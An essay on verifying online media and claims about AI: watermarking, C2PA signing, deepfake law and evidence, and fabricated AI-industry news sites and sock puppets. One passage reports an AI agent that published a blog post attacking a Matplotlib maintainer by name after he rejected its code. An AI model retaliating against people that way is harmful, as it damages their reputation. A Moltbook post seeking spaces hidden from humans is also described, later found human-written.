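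Google's SynthID watermark exposed the false Uber Eats badge in January. Like a fixed-pattern watermark, SynthID spreads a faint signal over the whole picture, but it uses neural networks, one trained to embed the mark and another to detect it after common edits.

Designers have to choose between a "robust" watermark, which should survive editing, and a "fragile" one, which should break at the slightest change and so reveal tampering. They also choose who may use the decoder. If everyone can, readers can check pictures for themselves, but an attacker can keep altering a picture until the decoder no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its decoder to the public.

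Text is much harder to mark. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing likely next words (strictly, pieces of words), so a watermark has to be hidden in those choices. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model picks words from one half slightly more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can count the words from the favoured halves, which should make up about 50% of ordinary text and might make up 60% of marked text.

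For a text of n words, the expected excess is 0.1n words, while the standard deviation from chance is about 0.5√n. In an essay of 2,500 words, the excess is 250 words and the standard deviation only 25. In a post of 25 words, both are 2.5 words, so the detector can barely distinguish the mark from chance. Some texts cannot carry a mark, since a model that has to name the capital of France cannot choose a different word. Paraphrasing also replaces the words that carry the signal. Young and colleagues conclude that every method of watermarking text is vulnerable to paraphrasing and works less well on short passages.

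Signed manifests do not fill this gap, because they need a file that can hold them, such as a PDF or an Office document, and text pasted into a post has nowhere to keep one. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to check claims about AI, because so many of those claims are short posts or screenshots of them. The argument for discounting online content still applies almost fully to these posts and screenshots.

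Signed documents are more promising. Microsoft's study suggests signing authentic transcripts and documents as well as photographs. If a chatbot's operator signed a full transcript, it would be far better evidence of what the chatbot wrote than any screenshot. Readers would still depend on the operator's honesty, and operators have little reason to volunteer embarrassing transcripts. Signing every transcript automatically would partly solve that.

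The third technique, fingerprinting, adds nothing to the file. (Mosseri used the word loosely, for signing.) A company computes a short code from a picture and stores it in a database to recognise the picture later. An ordinary hash can't be used to find edited copies, so fingerprinting systems usually use a "soft" hash, which is computed from a coarse version of the picture. For example, a program can shrink the picture to a grid of 64 grey squares and record whether each one is brighter or darker than average. A slightly retouched copy will give the same code or nearly the same. But two unrelated pictures can also share a code, so Young and colleagues want a person to review possible matches. Fingerprinting can also only find pictures whose codes are already in the database, so it is better suited to finding known illegal images than to checking a new photograph of a protest.

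### Sixty combinations

A watermark can make up for a lost manifest if it carries a reference number. The company that made the picture keeps a copy of the manifest in a registry. When a reader's software finds the watermark but no manifest, it takes these steps:

1. It reads the reference number from the watermark.
2. It fetches the manifest with that number from the registry and checks its signature.
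3. It computes the hash of the picture and compares it with the hash in the recovered manifest.

The last step, comparing hashes, matters most. The hashes match if a website has only removed the manifest, because the rest of the file is intact, but not if it has also compressed the picture. Even if the software has found the right manifest, it cannot tell compression from a malicious change by the hashes alone.

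Young and colleagues worked out the possible combinations of check results if a company used all three techniques together. They assumed that the company generated and signed the content online, in a secure data centre, and that its databases linked every watermark and fingerprint to a manifest. The manifest can be present with matching hashes, present with hashes that don't match, or missing. The watermark check has five possible results, which include a watermark that leads to a matching manifest, one whose manifest is missing from the registry, and no detectable watermark. The fingerprint check also has five. That would make 75 combinations, but they list 60, presumably because some results rule out others.

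Only 20 of the 60 justified high confidence, and in all 20 the picture exactly matched a signed hash in a manifest. Either a valid manifest came with the file, or a watermark led to a stored one. A watermark could help to find the manifest but could not replace it, because a robust watermark survives some edits and so cannot show that a picture is an exact copy. Fingerprints never gave high confidence without a match to a signed hash.

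The study counted logical possibilities and did not test a sample of files, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate of one third. It also notes that the possibilities are not equally likely, and that most files will have none of these marks until C2PA becomes more common. The authors expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to be able to defeat all three techniques.

They advise showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving the rest to forensic experts. One reason is that an attacker could use AI to make a trivial edit to a real photograph, so that a crude checker reports the whole picture as AI-made. A fuller display would show the original and the area of the edit. The advice seems sensible, but for now a tool that followed it would have nothing to report for most pictures.

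The high-confidence result also assumes a company's own data centre, where Microsoft can vouch that its assertions are accurate as well as unchanged. AI models often make pictures in data centres and cameras do not, so the result gives more support to marking AI content than to proving what is real. According to the same study, a conventional camera working offline cannot give high confidence and needs a secure compartment in its hardware.

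### How far to trust the signer's device

A signing service is harder to protect on a home computer than in a data centre, where the administrators want it to work properly and have many ways to protect it, because the home computer's owner may be the forger. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the secret key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using it. The owner could also alter the program that writes the assertions to make it describe an AI picture as a photograph.

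Android and iOS phones can detect whether someone has removed their built-in restrictions, and can report in a cryptographically secure way whether the signing program is running unmodified. Some expensive press cameras have secure chips that cheaper cameras lack.

C2PA has begun to take account of these differences. Its conformance programme, started in 2025, certifies cameras, software and certificate authorities. Under version 2.3 of the standard, launched in February 2026, a signing certificate can carry a security level that shows how well the device or program protects the signing process. A website could then treat a picture signed by a secure phone differently from one signed by a home computer, but readers who see the same badge on both will not know the difference. Young and colleagues warned in January that no guidance yet existed on how to display the levels, and that each platform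 might handle them in its own way.

Apple (2026) put more of the security into the camera with Reference Image, an optional mode introduced with the iPhone 18 Pro in which the sensor signs what it records. In a technical post a few days later, Apple (2026) objected that systems based on C2PA attach their records only after capture, when faked pixels may already have entered the phone's software. A failure anywhere in the chain of edits can also mislead a viewer, who has no way to notice it.

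Apple's system works in two stages. Gregory, whom the company briefed before the launch, compares the first to making a film negative. Each sensor creates its own secret key on the production line and never releases it. In the new mode, the sensor restarts in a state where its own software cannot alter the pixels, and it signs the raw data before passing them on. The phone collects a signed time token from Apple about every 15 minutes on average, and the most recent token proves that the picture was taken after that token was issued. The phone requests a second token after the shot, which gives the latest time the picture could have been taken.

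The raw data must be processed before anyone can view it as a picture. If the owner chooses to "develop" the negative, the phone sends it to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, process the data as little as possible and sign the result. The owner then has the ordinary photograph, which they can edit freely, and an unalterable reference image to compare it with. Apple says it cannot see the pictures. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so an outsider cannot link two of them to one phone. This is useful to photographers in dangerous places, because a C2PA record may tie a picture to a particular device or person.

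With C2PA, a reader may have to trust the camera maker, the editing software and the newspaper. Apple's system shortens that chain to one company, which the reader has to trust for everything. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) summarised comments from developers who objected that even the promise of anonymity relies on Apple's cloud. They also raised the old problem of photographing a screen. Apple runs a secret AI check on the raw data for signs of fraud and can revoke images from a suspect sensor, but Gregory notes that Apple's design paper does not specify whether the check looks for pictures of screens.

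### Who uses these systems

The C2PA steering committee includes much of the technology industry. Adobe, the BBC and Google already belonged when Meta joined in September 2024, according to the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024). C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined. OpenAI also uses the standard. But membership is weak evidence of how often users see a signed record, and Mosseri wrote his post more than a year after Meta joined.

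Several cameras and phones can sign pictures under the standard, including Google's Pixel 10, Leica's M11-P, Canon's EOS R1 and Nikon's Z6 III, although Nikon revoked its certificates in 2025 because of a flaw. Video signing has been slower to arrive. 小寺 describes Sony's PXW-Z300, from 2025, as the first camcorder to support C2PA, and says Sony has since extended video signing to some other cameras.

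Broadcasters want a signed record that lasts from the camera lens to the viewer's screen ("glass to glass"), but there are gaps later in the chain. Adobe Premiere supports C2PA records, but the specialised programs newsrooms use to edit video do not, and 小寺 adds that stations would also need to upgrade their archives, video servers and encoders. One recommendation is that broadcasters measure how many signed records survive their workflow. This is good advice because a signature can't help viewers if an editing program discards it.

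Apple's Reference Image is still limited. It works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro models, which went on sale on 18 September 2026, and users must turn it on. At launch, Apple left out China entirely, citing regulatory requirements, and people in the EU could view reference images but not take them. Apple also promised that a software update due later in 2026 would add Google's SynthID watermark to most pictures people edit with Apple's AI tools. That would probably be a bigger step towards a common system than Reference Image itself, because Apple is Google's main rival in phones.

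### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly concentrated on marking AI content. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form, as far as this is technically feasible. The requirement was due to apply to all such systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, gave older systems more time. Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August had to comply at once, while older ones had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

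The amendment therefore gave existing systems four extra months and left the duty in place. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay did not cover the Act's other transparency duties, such as those on people who use AI to make deepfakes. The extra time has now run out. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

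The rule covers text despite the technical difficulties. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text written by its Claude models. Experts rejected claims that such marks make the writing worse. Their view is plausible because watermarking can work by selecting among equally good words, but this does not make a 25-word post easier to check.

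California's AI Transparency Act goes further and takes effect in stages. Young and colleagues set out the timetable as it stood in January 2026:

| Date | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden mark in AI content, offer users a visible one, and provide a public detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data in a standard format, keep it where feasible, and let users inspect it |
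| January 2027 | Sites that host AI systems | Stop knowingly offering systems that do not add the required marks |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders for sale in California | Give users the option of adding a hidden record of origin |

The hidden marks must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Microsoft's researchers think lawmakers have asked for more than the technology can deliver. They also worry that the duty on platforms may lead platforms to display conventional metadata, which anyone can edit, next to signed manifests. A reader might then trust a date that a forger had typed in.

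China has required labels for longer. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require providers to mark AI content, keep logs and add conspicuous labels where content might mislead the public. They also forbid anyone from deleting or hiding the labels. Since 1 September 2025, further measures have also required providers to put a hidden label in the file's metadata and platforms to check for it.

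All these marking duties work only if the provider cooperates. A forger who runs a freely available model on a home computer can leave the mark out. Marks will therefore catch careless hoaxers, like the man with the Uber Eats badge, more often than careful ones, and an unmarked picture may still be synthetic. California's rule for 2028 avoids this problem because it applies to cameras, and honest photographers have good reason to leave the signature on.

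## The case for trusting sources instead of files

A valid signature shows who signed a picture, but viewers still have to decide whether to believe the signer. Supporters of the third response think people have always had to judge the source of a recording, and that good fakes only make this harder to ignore. In their view, people can still find out what happened, but they can no longer rely on the recording alone.

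Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Barry Stroud. A man wakes up in a locked room full of televisions. He can't tell whether the screens show real events, and comparing them with one another doesn't help, because they could all be wrong. People who learn about distant events from video are in a slightly better position, since they can check some of it, but nobody can check every clip on the news. Descartes faced a similar problem about his own perceptions and turned to God as an outside guarantee that they were accurate. For video, Harris gives that role to sources known to be honest and competent.

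The likelihood ratio for a clip depends on how often its source would show such a clip if the event had not happened. An anonymous account might do so often, while a broadcaster that checks its footage and would suffer for a mistake should do so rarely. The same file can therefore be weak evidence from the account and strong evidence from the broadcaster.

### Three claims about deepfakes

Habgood-Coote argues against three claims he finds throughout the writing on deepfakes: that deepfakes will have terrible effects on how people come to know things, that they have no precedent, and that the solutions are technical.

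Habgood-Coote's main opponent on the first claim is Rini, who thinks that watching a video used to be a way of seeing for oneself, and that deepfakes force viewers to rely on whoever made it. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers were already relying on other people, though not on any one person. He takes the idea from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg. Someone who thinks "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now" is relying on newspapers, broadcasters and gossip all at once. Similarly, people kept trusting news photographs after digital editing made them easy to alter, because the profession punishes manipulation as misconduct.

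If this is right, deepfakes add to rule-breaking that was already common, such as misleading edits and old footage with new captions. They make videos less reliable but don't turn them into a different kind of evidence. This seems a good answer to Rini's claim about what kind of knowledge videos give, but a weaker answer to the worry about how much they give, because a large enough drop in reliability would be just as bad. Habgood-Coote accepts that a practice can't survive catastrophic rule-breaking, but he argues that anyone who considers deepfakes catastrophic would have to distrust recordings in general, given how common faking used to be. But the amount of faking depends partly on its cost, which has fallen sharply since he wrote in 2023.

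The second claim, that deepfakes have no precedent, is false. In the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits that seemed to show the ghosts of dead relatives floating behind his sitters. After his trial in 1869, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1898 film-makers used toy boats to fake footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War. In 1985 the *Whole Earth Review* put a doctored photograph of a UFO on its cover and announced the end of photography as evidence. These alarms were premature, which is a reason to expect that people will adapt again. But adapting may take a long time, since American newspapers printed faked pictures for decades before photojournalists turned against the practice.

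Habgood-Coote thinks technical solutions distract people from social ones. He would rather remove the profits from deepfake pornography, close the forums where people share it and turn "deepfake" into a term of professional contempt. He also cites as a precedent the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, which Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started in 2014 to expose Twitter accounts whose operators were pretending to be Black. This is more encouraging than the example of press photographers because these operators were anonymous, but a community can only shame people for fakes that it identifies.

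### Whether the damage has arrived

Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, replies more directly to Rini, who expected deepfakes to throw elections into confusion. If she were right, he says, there should be signs by now, and he finds none. He cites a study of attempts to sway voters with deepfakes in ten countries during 2023, which concluded that they had little effect. By contrast, pornographic deepfakes harmed women almost immediately, and those cases are well documented.

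Cavedon-Taylor gives three reasons to reject a possible defense of Rini, that the political damage will come once fakes are perfect. Cloned voices were already good enough in 2019 to persuade an employee of a British energy company, who knew the chief executive's voice, to transfer $243,000 to fraudsters. An imperfect fake can also fool people who glance at it on a phone and share it. And a disgusting fake can hurt a candidate by association even if nobody believes it.

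These are good reasons to doubt that perfection is what matters. But the effect of any single video on an election is hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring. That evidence would also bear on just one of Rini's predictions. Her larger worry was that speakers would become careless with the truth once they stopped fearing recordings, and that might not show up in election results.

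Cavedon-Taylor suspects that deepfakes have done little political harm because voters already doubt much of what they hear in politics. If politicians became more honest, voters would probably become more trusting, and forgers would have more to gain. He calls this a catch-22 but presents it only as a possibility. It would be a problem for anyone who recommends trusting good sources, because a source with a better reputation is more useful to a forger. The best reply is that trust can be selective, since a viewer can trust a broadcaster without trusting every clip that carries its logo.

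Some philosophers hope that fakes will lose their power as people get used to them. Cavedon-Taylor, in *Deepfakes*, a survey of the debate, compares this to hoping that internet trolling would die out once it became normal. Trolling became both normal and more sophisticated.

### How a witness authenticates a recording

Courts are a hard test for the source view, because people who bring evidence often have strong reasons to lie. In American federal courts, a party who wants to use a recording must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. This standard is low, and the jury then decides how much weight the recording deserves.

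1. A witness who saw the event testifies that the recording shows it fairly and accurately. In theory, the recording then only illustrates what the witness says, so lawyers call it "pictorial testimony".
2. A witness who did not see the event explains why the system that recorded it is reliable. The recording then counts as evidence in its own right, as a "silent witness". In a bank robbery case decided in 1976, the camera started only after the staff had been locked in the vault, so none of them could vouch for the pictures. Other witnesses explained how the film was loaded, what set off the camera, who handled the film afterwards and how it was developed.

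Either way, a named person answers for the recording under oath and can face questions from the other side.

In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) ask whether this system could cope with fakes that cost nothing to make and that no expert or software could tell from real recordings. They think it could, because courts have dealt with undetectable fakes for centuries in the form of lies. People who try to tell lies from true statements are right only about 54% of the time, and professionals do little better.

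Medieval courts left the problem to God. The accused might have to carry a piece of hot iron for nine paces, and three days later the court would inspect the burns. After the Church withdrew its support for such ordeals in 1215, judges came to rely heavily on sealed documents and barred testimony from whole groups they expected to lie, including both parties to a civil dispute. From the 1840s, legislators on both sides of the Atlantic began to abolish these bans. They could do so because lawyers could cross-examine a witness and compare the story with everything else the jury had heard, not because jurors had become better at reading faces.

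Courts at first disagreed about how far to trust photographs. In 1881, New York's highest court treated a photograph much like a painting, as an aid that needed support from other testimony. A year later, the Supreme Court of Georgia accepted a picture of a murder victim's wound, reasoning that no witness could be more truthful than the sun. New York's more cautious approach prevailed, although courts later added the silent-witness theory, which allows a photograph into evidence without a witness to confirm what it shows. Diamantis and colleagues conclude that courts have usually responded to evidence that is easy to fake by asking for more evidence, and they expect courts to do the same with deepfakes.

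In a hypothetical lawsuit over a car crash, a passer-by was filming her dog doing a trick and caught the collision in the background. Her video shows that the plaintiff had a green light. She testifies that she didn't notice the crash at the time, and she brings her phone with the original file on it. AI could have produced the video, but she has no reason to fake it and commit perjury for strangers. To challenge the video, the other side would need more than the possibility of a deepfake. An Illinois appeals court reasoned similarly in 2020, when it refused to treat all recordings as suspect just because people can manipulate them.

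Trusting a witness is easy when the witness has nothing to gain, but harder when they do. In a British custody dispute, a mother submitted manipulated audio that made her former husband sound dangerous. The person vouching for a recording like that has an obvious motive to lie, and may be the only other person who was there. Diamantis and colleagues would generally leave such evidence to the jury and, if courts ever need to exclude recordings, would exclude only those from witnesses with a plausible reason to lie.

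The history is also less reassuring than they suggest. Courts kept working after they let in evidence that was easy to fake, but the history doesn't show how often they reached the right verdict, which nobody can measure directly. And a person scrolling through social media can look for other evidence, as courts do, but can't call witnesses or make anyone produce it.

### Whether courts need new rules

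Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm have made the most prominent American proposal for a stricter rule. Normally, a judge can exclude relevant evidence as prejudicial only if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. For electronic evidence that may be fake, Grossman and Grimm would make the party offering it show that its value outweighs the prejudice. In close cases, judges would then exclude evidence that now goes to the jury. Grossman and Grimm worry that jurors will struggle to disregard a convincing fake once they have seen it.

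Rebecca Delfino wants the judge alone to decide whether a recording is authentic, and John LaMonaca wants corroboration. These proposals and the Grossman-Grimm rule would all stop some fakes, but they would also burden an honest person whose only evidence is a phone recording. Under the Grossman-Grimm rule, an opponent could also gain by casting suspicion on a genuine recording.

Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, argues that the existing rules are good enough because people adjust their trust as forgery changes. He says people start with a "base rate" of trust in each type of evidence, which depends on how common forgeries are. Most people accept banknotes without checking them because counterfeits are rare, but they know that witnesses often lie. These rates change with technology. A printed letterhead used to be harder to forge than a handwritten note, and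 now it is probably easier. If deepfakes become common, he expects jurors to trust video less and pay more attention to the person presenting it.

Cheng thinks the theory of pictorial testimony was backwards when images were hard to fake, since people believed the witness because of the picture, not the other way round. Ironically, he says, the theory will become correct if fakes become free and undetectable.

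His argument depends on jurors adjusting their trust by about the right amount. He admits they may be slow to do so, and compares this to their tendency to trust eyewitnesses too much. Courts generally handle that problem with cross-examination and expert testimony, without special rules. But if jurors still overrate eyewitnesses after all this time, the comparison gives little reassurance about video.

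For now, federal rule-makers hold a position close to Cheng's. In 2014 the committee that advises on the federal rules of evidence rejected a general rule for authenticating digital material. It discussed deepfakes again in May 2025, when the consensus favoured drafting a rule to keep in reserve in case courts need it. The committee had gone no further when Cheng published his essay in April 2026.

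### How a newsroom establishes a fact

Reporters can do some of what a court does, though they can't put anyone under oath. Suppose a reporter hears that an AI company has shelved a new model after it failed a safety test.

1. Source. The reporter finds out who the informant is and how they know. Someone who was in the meeting is worth more than someone who heard about it over lunch.
2. Corroboration. The reporter looks for a second person, or a record, that does not depend on the first. The company also gets a chance to respond.
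3. Accountability. The newspaper publishes the story under its own name, corrects any mistakes in public, and loses readers or lawsuits if it makes too many.

A forger can attack the first two steps together. One person with a chatbot and a cloned voice can play both the informant and the helpful colleague, and can build a website for a consultancy that lists both as staff. The reporter then seems to have three pieces of evidence, but all three come from the same person. The man who fooled Reddit about food delivery apps failed because he couldn't produce a coworker, and a better-prepared hoaxer might have had one ready.

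The remedy is for the reporter to use contacts that the informant did not supply, such as the company's main number or a former employee whom the newspaper's staff have known for years. This takes time, and a real informant may reasonably fear that such calls will expose them.

Viewers have a somewhat easier task. If a forged clip appears to show a CNN presenter introducing false footage, they can check CNN's own channel. Diamantis and colleagues point out that this doesn't help CNN, which still has to judge what strangers send in. According to Cavedon-Taylor's survey, Harris himself accepts that deepfakes put a new burden on sources, which may have to use less outside material.

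To see how heavy the burden could become, suppose a newsroom broadcasts every genuine clip it receives and every fake it fails to catch.

| Fakes among clips received | Fakes the newsroom catches | Fakes among clips broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In the second row, the newsroom is as careful as before, but its broadcasts have become about ninety times less reliable. To be as reliable as it was, it has to let through only one fake in a thousand instead of one in ten. Part of Rini's worry therefore still applies when people trust sources instead of files. A source earned its good record when fewer people were trying to fool it, and viewers can't easily see whether its checks have improved enough since then.

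### The Ars Technica withdrawal

In February 2026 Ars Technica, a trusted and long-established technology news site, got a story about AI badly wrong, though no forger was trying to fool it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the popular charting program Matplotlib, had turned down code submitted by an AI agent, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Ars Technica's article about the dispute attributed quotes to Shambaugh that he had never said or written.

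Shambaugh pointed this out publicly. The site withdrew the article within days, and its editor, Ken Fisher, apologised and acknowledged that an AI tool had generated the quotations.

People who discount online content can fairly say they warned about this. The quotations looked ordinary and appeared under a respected name, so readers had no reason to doubt them. Ars Technica's reputation did not prevent the mistake, but an email to Shambaugh before publication probably would have.

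People who trust sources can point to the correction that followed. Shambaugh knew whom to complain to, and the site had a reputation to protect, so it admitted the error under its own name. An anonymous account would have had little reason to do that. Readers who came back to the story learned that the quotations were false.

The correction is weaker evidence for the source view than it first appears, because it depended on a real person who read the article and knew what he had said. If the AI tool had invented an unnamed engineer along with the quotations, nobody would have been able to object. Corrections cover only the errors that someone catches, so readers can't infer from them how many remain. They are still a mildly good sign, because an outlet that never publishes any is more likely hiding its mistakes than making none.

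### Speakers without a reputation

A good reputation takes years to earn, but one careless employee can quickly damage it, and a forger can exploit it within minutes by copying a logo or a presenter's face. Harris concedes that people sometimes fail to trust sources that deserve it and trust sources that don't. Some people did not believe the Moon landing was real even though widely trusted broadcasters had shown it live, and audiences who trust a source too much can miss obvious signs of manipulation.

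Trusting sources also favours those that are already well known. Habgood-Coote complains that many proposed remedies for deepfakes strengthen established media without fixing their faults. Established practices can be wrong for a long time. Until the 1980s, manufacturers designed photographic film around white skin, so honest photographers following normal procedures produced pictures that misrepresented people with darker skin.

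Cheng sees the same danger in court. If proof depends on trust, groups that jurors distrust will find it harder to prove anything. Experts can face the same problem if jurors distrust doctors or scientists as a class. He fears a society that can't agree on any trusted sources more than he fears deepfakes, and he doesn't think rules of evidence can fix that disagreement.

In disputes about AI, the better-known source may also have the stronger motive to mislead. Suppose an unknown contractor truthfully reports that a company hid the results of a safety test, and the company denies it. The company has a press office, a famous name and a long public record, so a reader who trusts the better-known source will believe the false denial.

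Readers can judge a source better by what it has been right about and what it stands to gain than by how well known it is. The contractor can also take the story to a reporter, who can check it and back it with the newspaper's reputation. But that only helps people a reporter will listen to.

Recordings used to reduce the need to trust a source. Distrust of police testimony led to the widespread use of body cameras, as Cheng notes, because video could settle disputes in which neither side would take the other's word. Rini's worry is hardest to answer here. A stranger with a genuine recording once needed neither a reputation nor a sponsor, but will need one or the other if recordings become only as credible as the people who vouch for them.

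## How much online talk about AI is fabricated, and who can tell

The strict response makes sense only if much of what people read online is fabricated and they cannot tell which part. The debate about AI is a good place to check both conditions, because AI companies, their critics and foreign governments all have reasons to manipulate it, and investigators have published detailed analyses of several attempts.

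### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, to ask for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The email gave the full title of an article that supposedly did not exist yet, and it offered only a written interview. Calvin passed it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which investigates AI companies.

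In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) reports finding nobody called Michael Chen with any link to the news site Acutus. The site had published 94 articles in less than four months but named no editors or authors. Johnston ran every article through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, which rated 69% as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so, and classed the remaining three articles as human-written.

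He then read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. It included parts of the operators' private editing screen, such as a box for "AI Background Context" and a button marked "Generate Story Draft". Other labels referred to an "AI interviewer" and to interviews that "the agent" would submit. He also found the internal record of how each article was produced, at a public address on the site. An AI reviewer flagged problems in the drafts, and someone typically cleared the whole list in 44 seconds and published the article 10 seconds later. Of the 94 articles, 42 were published while the reviewer's overall verdict was still "needs_revision".

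The code is much better evidence than the detector's score. Even if Pangram never makes mistakes, a human reporter who had a chatbot rewrite every draft would get a similar score. The operators wrote the code themselves while telling readers that the site offered "independent reporting", and they had no reason to plant evidence against themselves. A site with real reporters might have bought such software and left it unused, but the timestamps make that hard to believe.

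The evidence about Michael Chen is a little weaker. The code shows that the operators had built or planned an AI interviewer, which would explain why Calvin could not get a phone call, but a person could still have sent the email. At least one expert did answer questions. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with what he thought was a group of independent journalists.

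Johnston's account of who paid for the site is more speculative. Only four posts on X linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or retweeted two of them. Acutus quoted Hynes as an expert, and its articles suited several of his firm's clients. One client is Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that may raise and spend unlimited sums). The super PAC has $125 million and opposes state regulation of AI. Its main backers are Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. About 15% of Acutus's articles were about AI, and their arguments closely resembled the super PAC's.

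Each claim is plausible, but all of them together are less likely than any one alone. If there is an 80% chance that Hynes's firm ran the site, an 80% chance that Targeted Victory commissioned the AI articles, and an 80% chance that Leading the Future paid for them, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%. Johnston himself wrote that the super PAC "may be" using Acutus.

The super PAC's denial made part of the story more likely. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Leading the Future said that it had not known about or used the platform, but that a vendor apparently had used it "without our knowledge", and that it had dropped the vendor. The claim of ignorance is weak evidence, like the delivery companies' denials in January, but the admission about the vendor is more believable because it was against the super PAC's interest.

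Other outlets soon reported the story, including Tom's Hardware in *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. They all relied on one investigation, by a group with its own quarrel with the industry. But the code was public, so a sceptic could check the central finding without trusting Johnston.

Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) calls Acutus a dismal failure with almost no traffic, and notes that the site published nothing new after it was exposed.

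### "John Doomer" and other invented people

Some weeks later Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported on two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, while "John Doomer" posted as someone with an extreme fear of it. Lorenz and Johnston connected both accounts to Build American AI, the super PAC's sister organisation.

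Posts from the John Doomer account included a prediction of an AI apocalypse within a year and a boast about mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog the cooling in their data centres. Another post answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Two weeks later, someone attacked the property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. People associated with the super PAC blamed this kind of language for the attack. If their own side ran the account, that side was fabricating evidence for its own complaint.

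Part of the case rests on who spread the posts. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says that people affiliated with Leading the Future did almost all of the amplifying, including its leader, Josh Vlasto, and Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. This proves little about "Doomers are dumb", because the super PAC's allies would enjoy those jokes whoever wrote them. Spreading an opponent's posts is more suspicious, but people also do that to make the opponent look bad. The account could also have been a private individual's parody, as its name suggests.

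The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies. Its headline says the super PAC is "funding" calls for violence, but the text describes only accounts tied to people connected to the super PAC.

An OpenAI spokesperson said in May that the company had no corporate affiliation with either organisation and had given them no funding or other support. In June it added that Brockman, who gave Leading the Future $25 million, had acted in a personal capacity. Obsolete, however, reports that Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter that same month. OpenAI again denied being one. These statements concern funding and don't establish who wrote John Doomer's posts.

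A much larger network came to light in November. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, also by Johnston, identifies more than 400 apparent sock puppets, accounts whose operators pose as someone else. For a year they had sided with the chipmaker Nvidia in arguments over selling AI chips to China. They claimed to be day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist, among others. X listed about 80% of them as based in the United States, but nearly all of those listings carried a warning that the location might be wrong. Six accounts defended Nvidia's Jensen Huang in almost the same words, and one posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes. Johnston traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried but failed to find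 out who was behind them.

Some misleading posts come from real people. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to share articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Their links passed through a hidden tracking address that a marketing firm, Urban Legend, appears to use to count clicks. Most of the posts did not mention payment. No AI detector would catch these influencers, because their identities are real, and a strict count of fabricated content would leave them out. But they mislead readers about what people think of AI in much the same way as sock puppets do.

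Some online opposition to the AI industry has been fabricated too. In August, Radio Big Boy (2026) reported on campaigns that used AI to write posts against American data centres, and fake American accounts to spread them. The research firm Graphika counted 119 such accounts on 10 platforms and linked them to a Chinese state-affiliated operation. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said neither of the two campaigns he described seemed to have attracted much authentic engagement.

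Johnston's group, which criticises the AI industry, found most of the known fakes that favour the industry. OpenAI, which needs data centres, was among those who exposed the fakes opposing data centres. Both may be right, but neither has much incentive to look for fakes on its own side, so the known cases depend partly on who was looking.

### Humans posing as machines

On Moltbook, the forum for AI agents that opened in January, a human posed as a bot. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known researchers in the field, called the forum "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. ("Takeoff" means AI abruptly surpassing human abilities.) He shared screenshots of a post in which an agent appeared to ask for private spaces where humans could not watch. Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review then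 found that a human pretending to be a bot had written the post. Karpathy later called the site a "dumpster fire".

His expertise did not protect him. He knew that language models could write such a post, so nothing about it looked wrong. He needed to know who had typed it, and he could not determine that from the text.

Business Today overstated the human role when it claimed in its headline that humans wrote the viral posts, but the passage it quotes from MIT Technology Review is about only the post that Karpathy shared. Li's study of posting times could not classify nearly a third of accounts either way.

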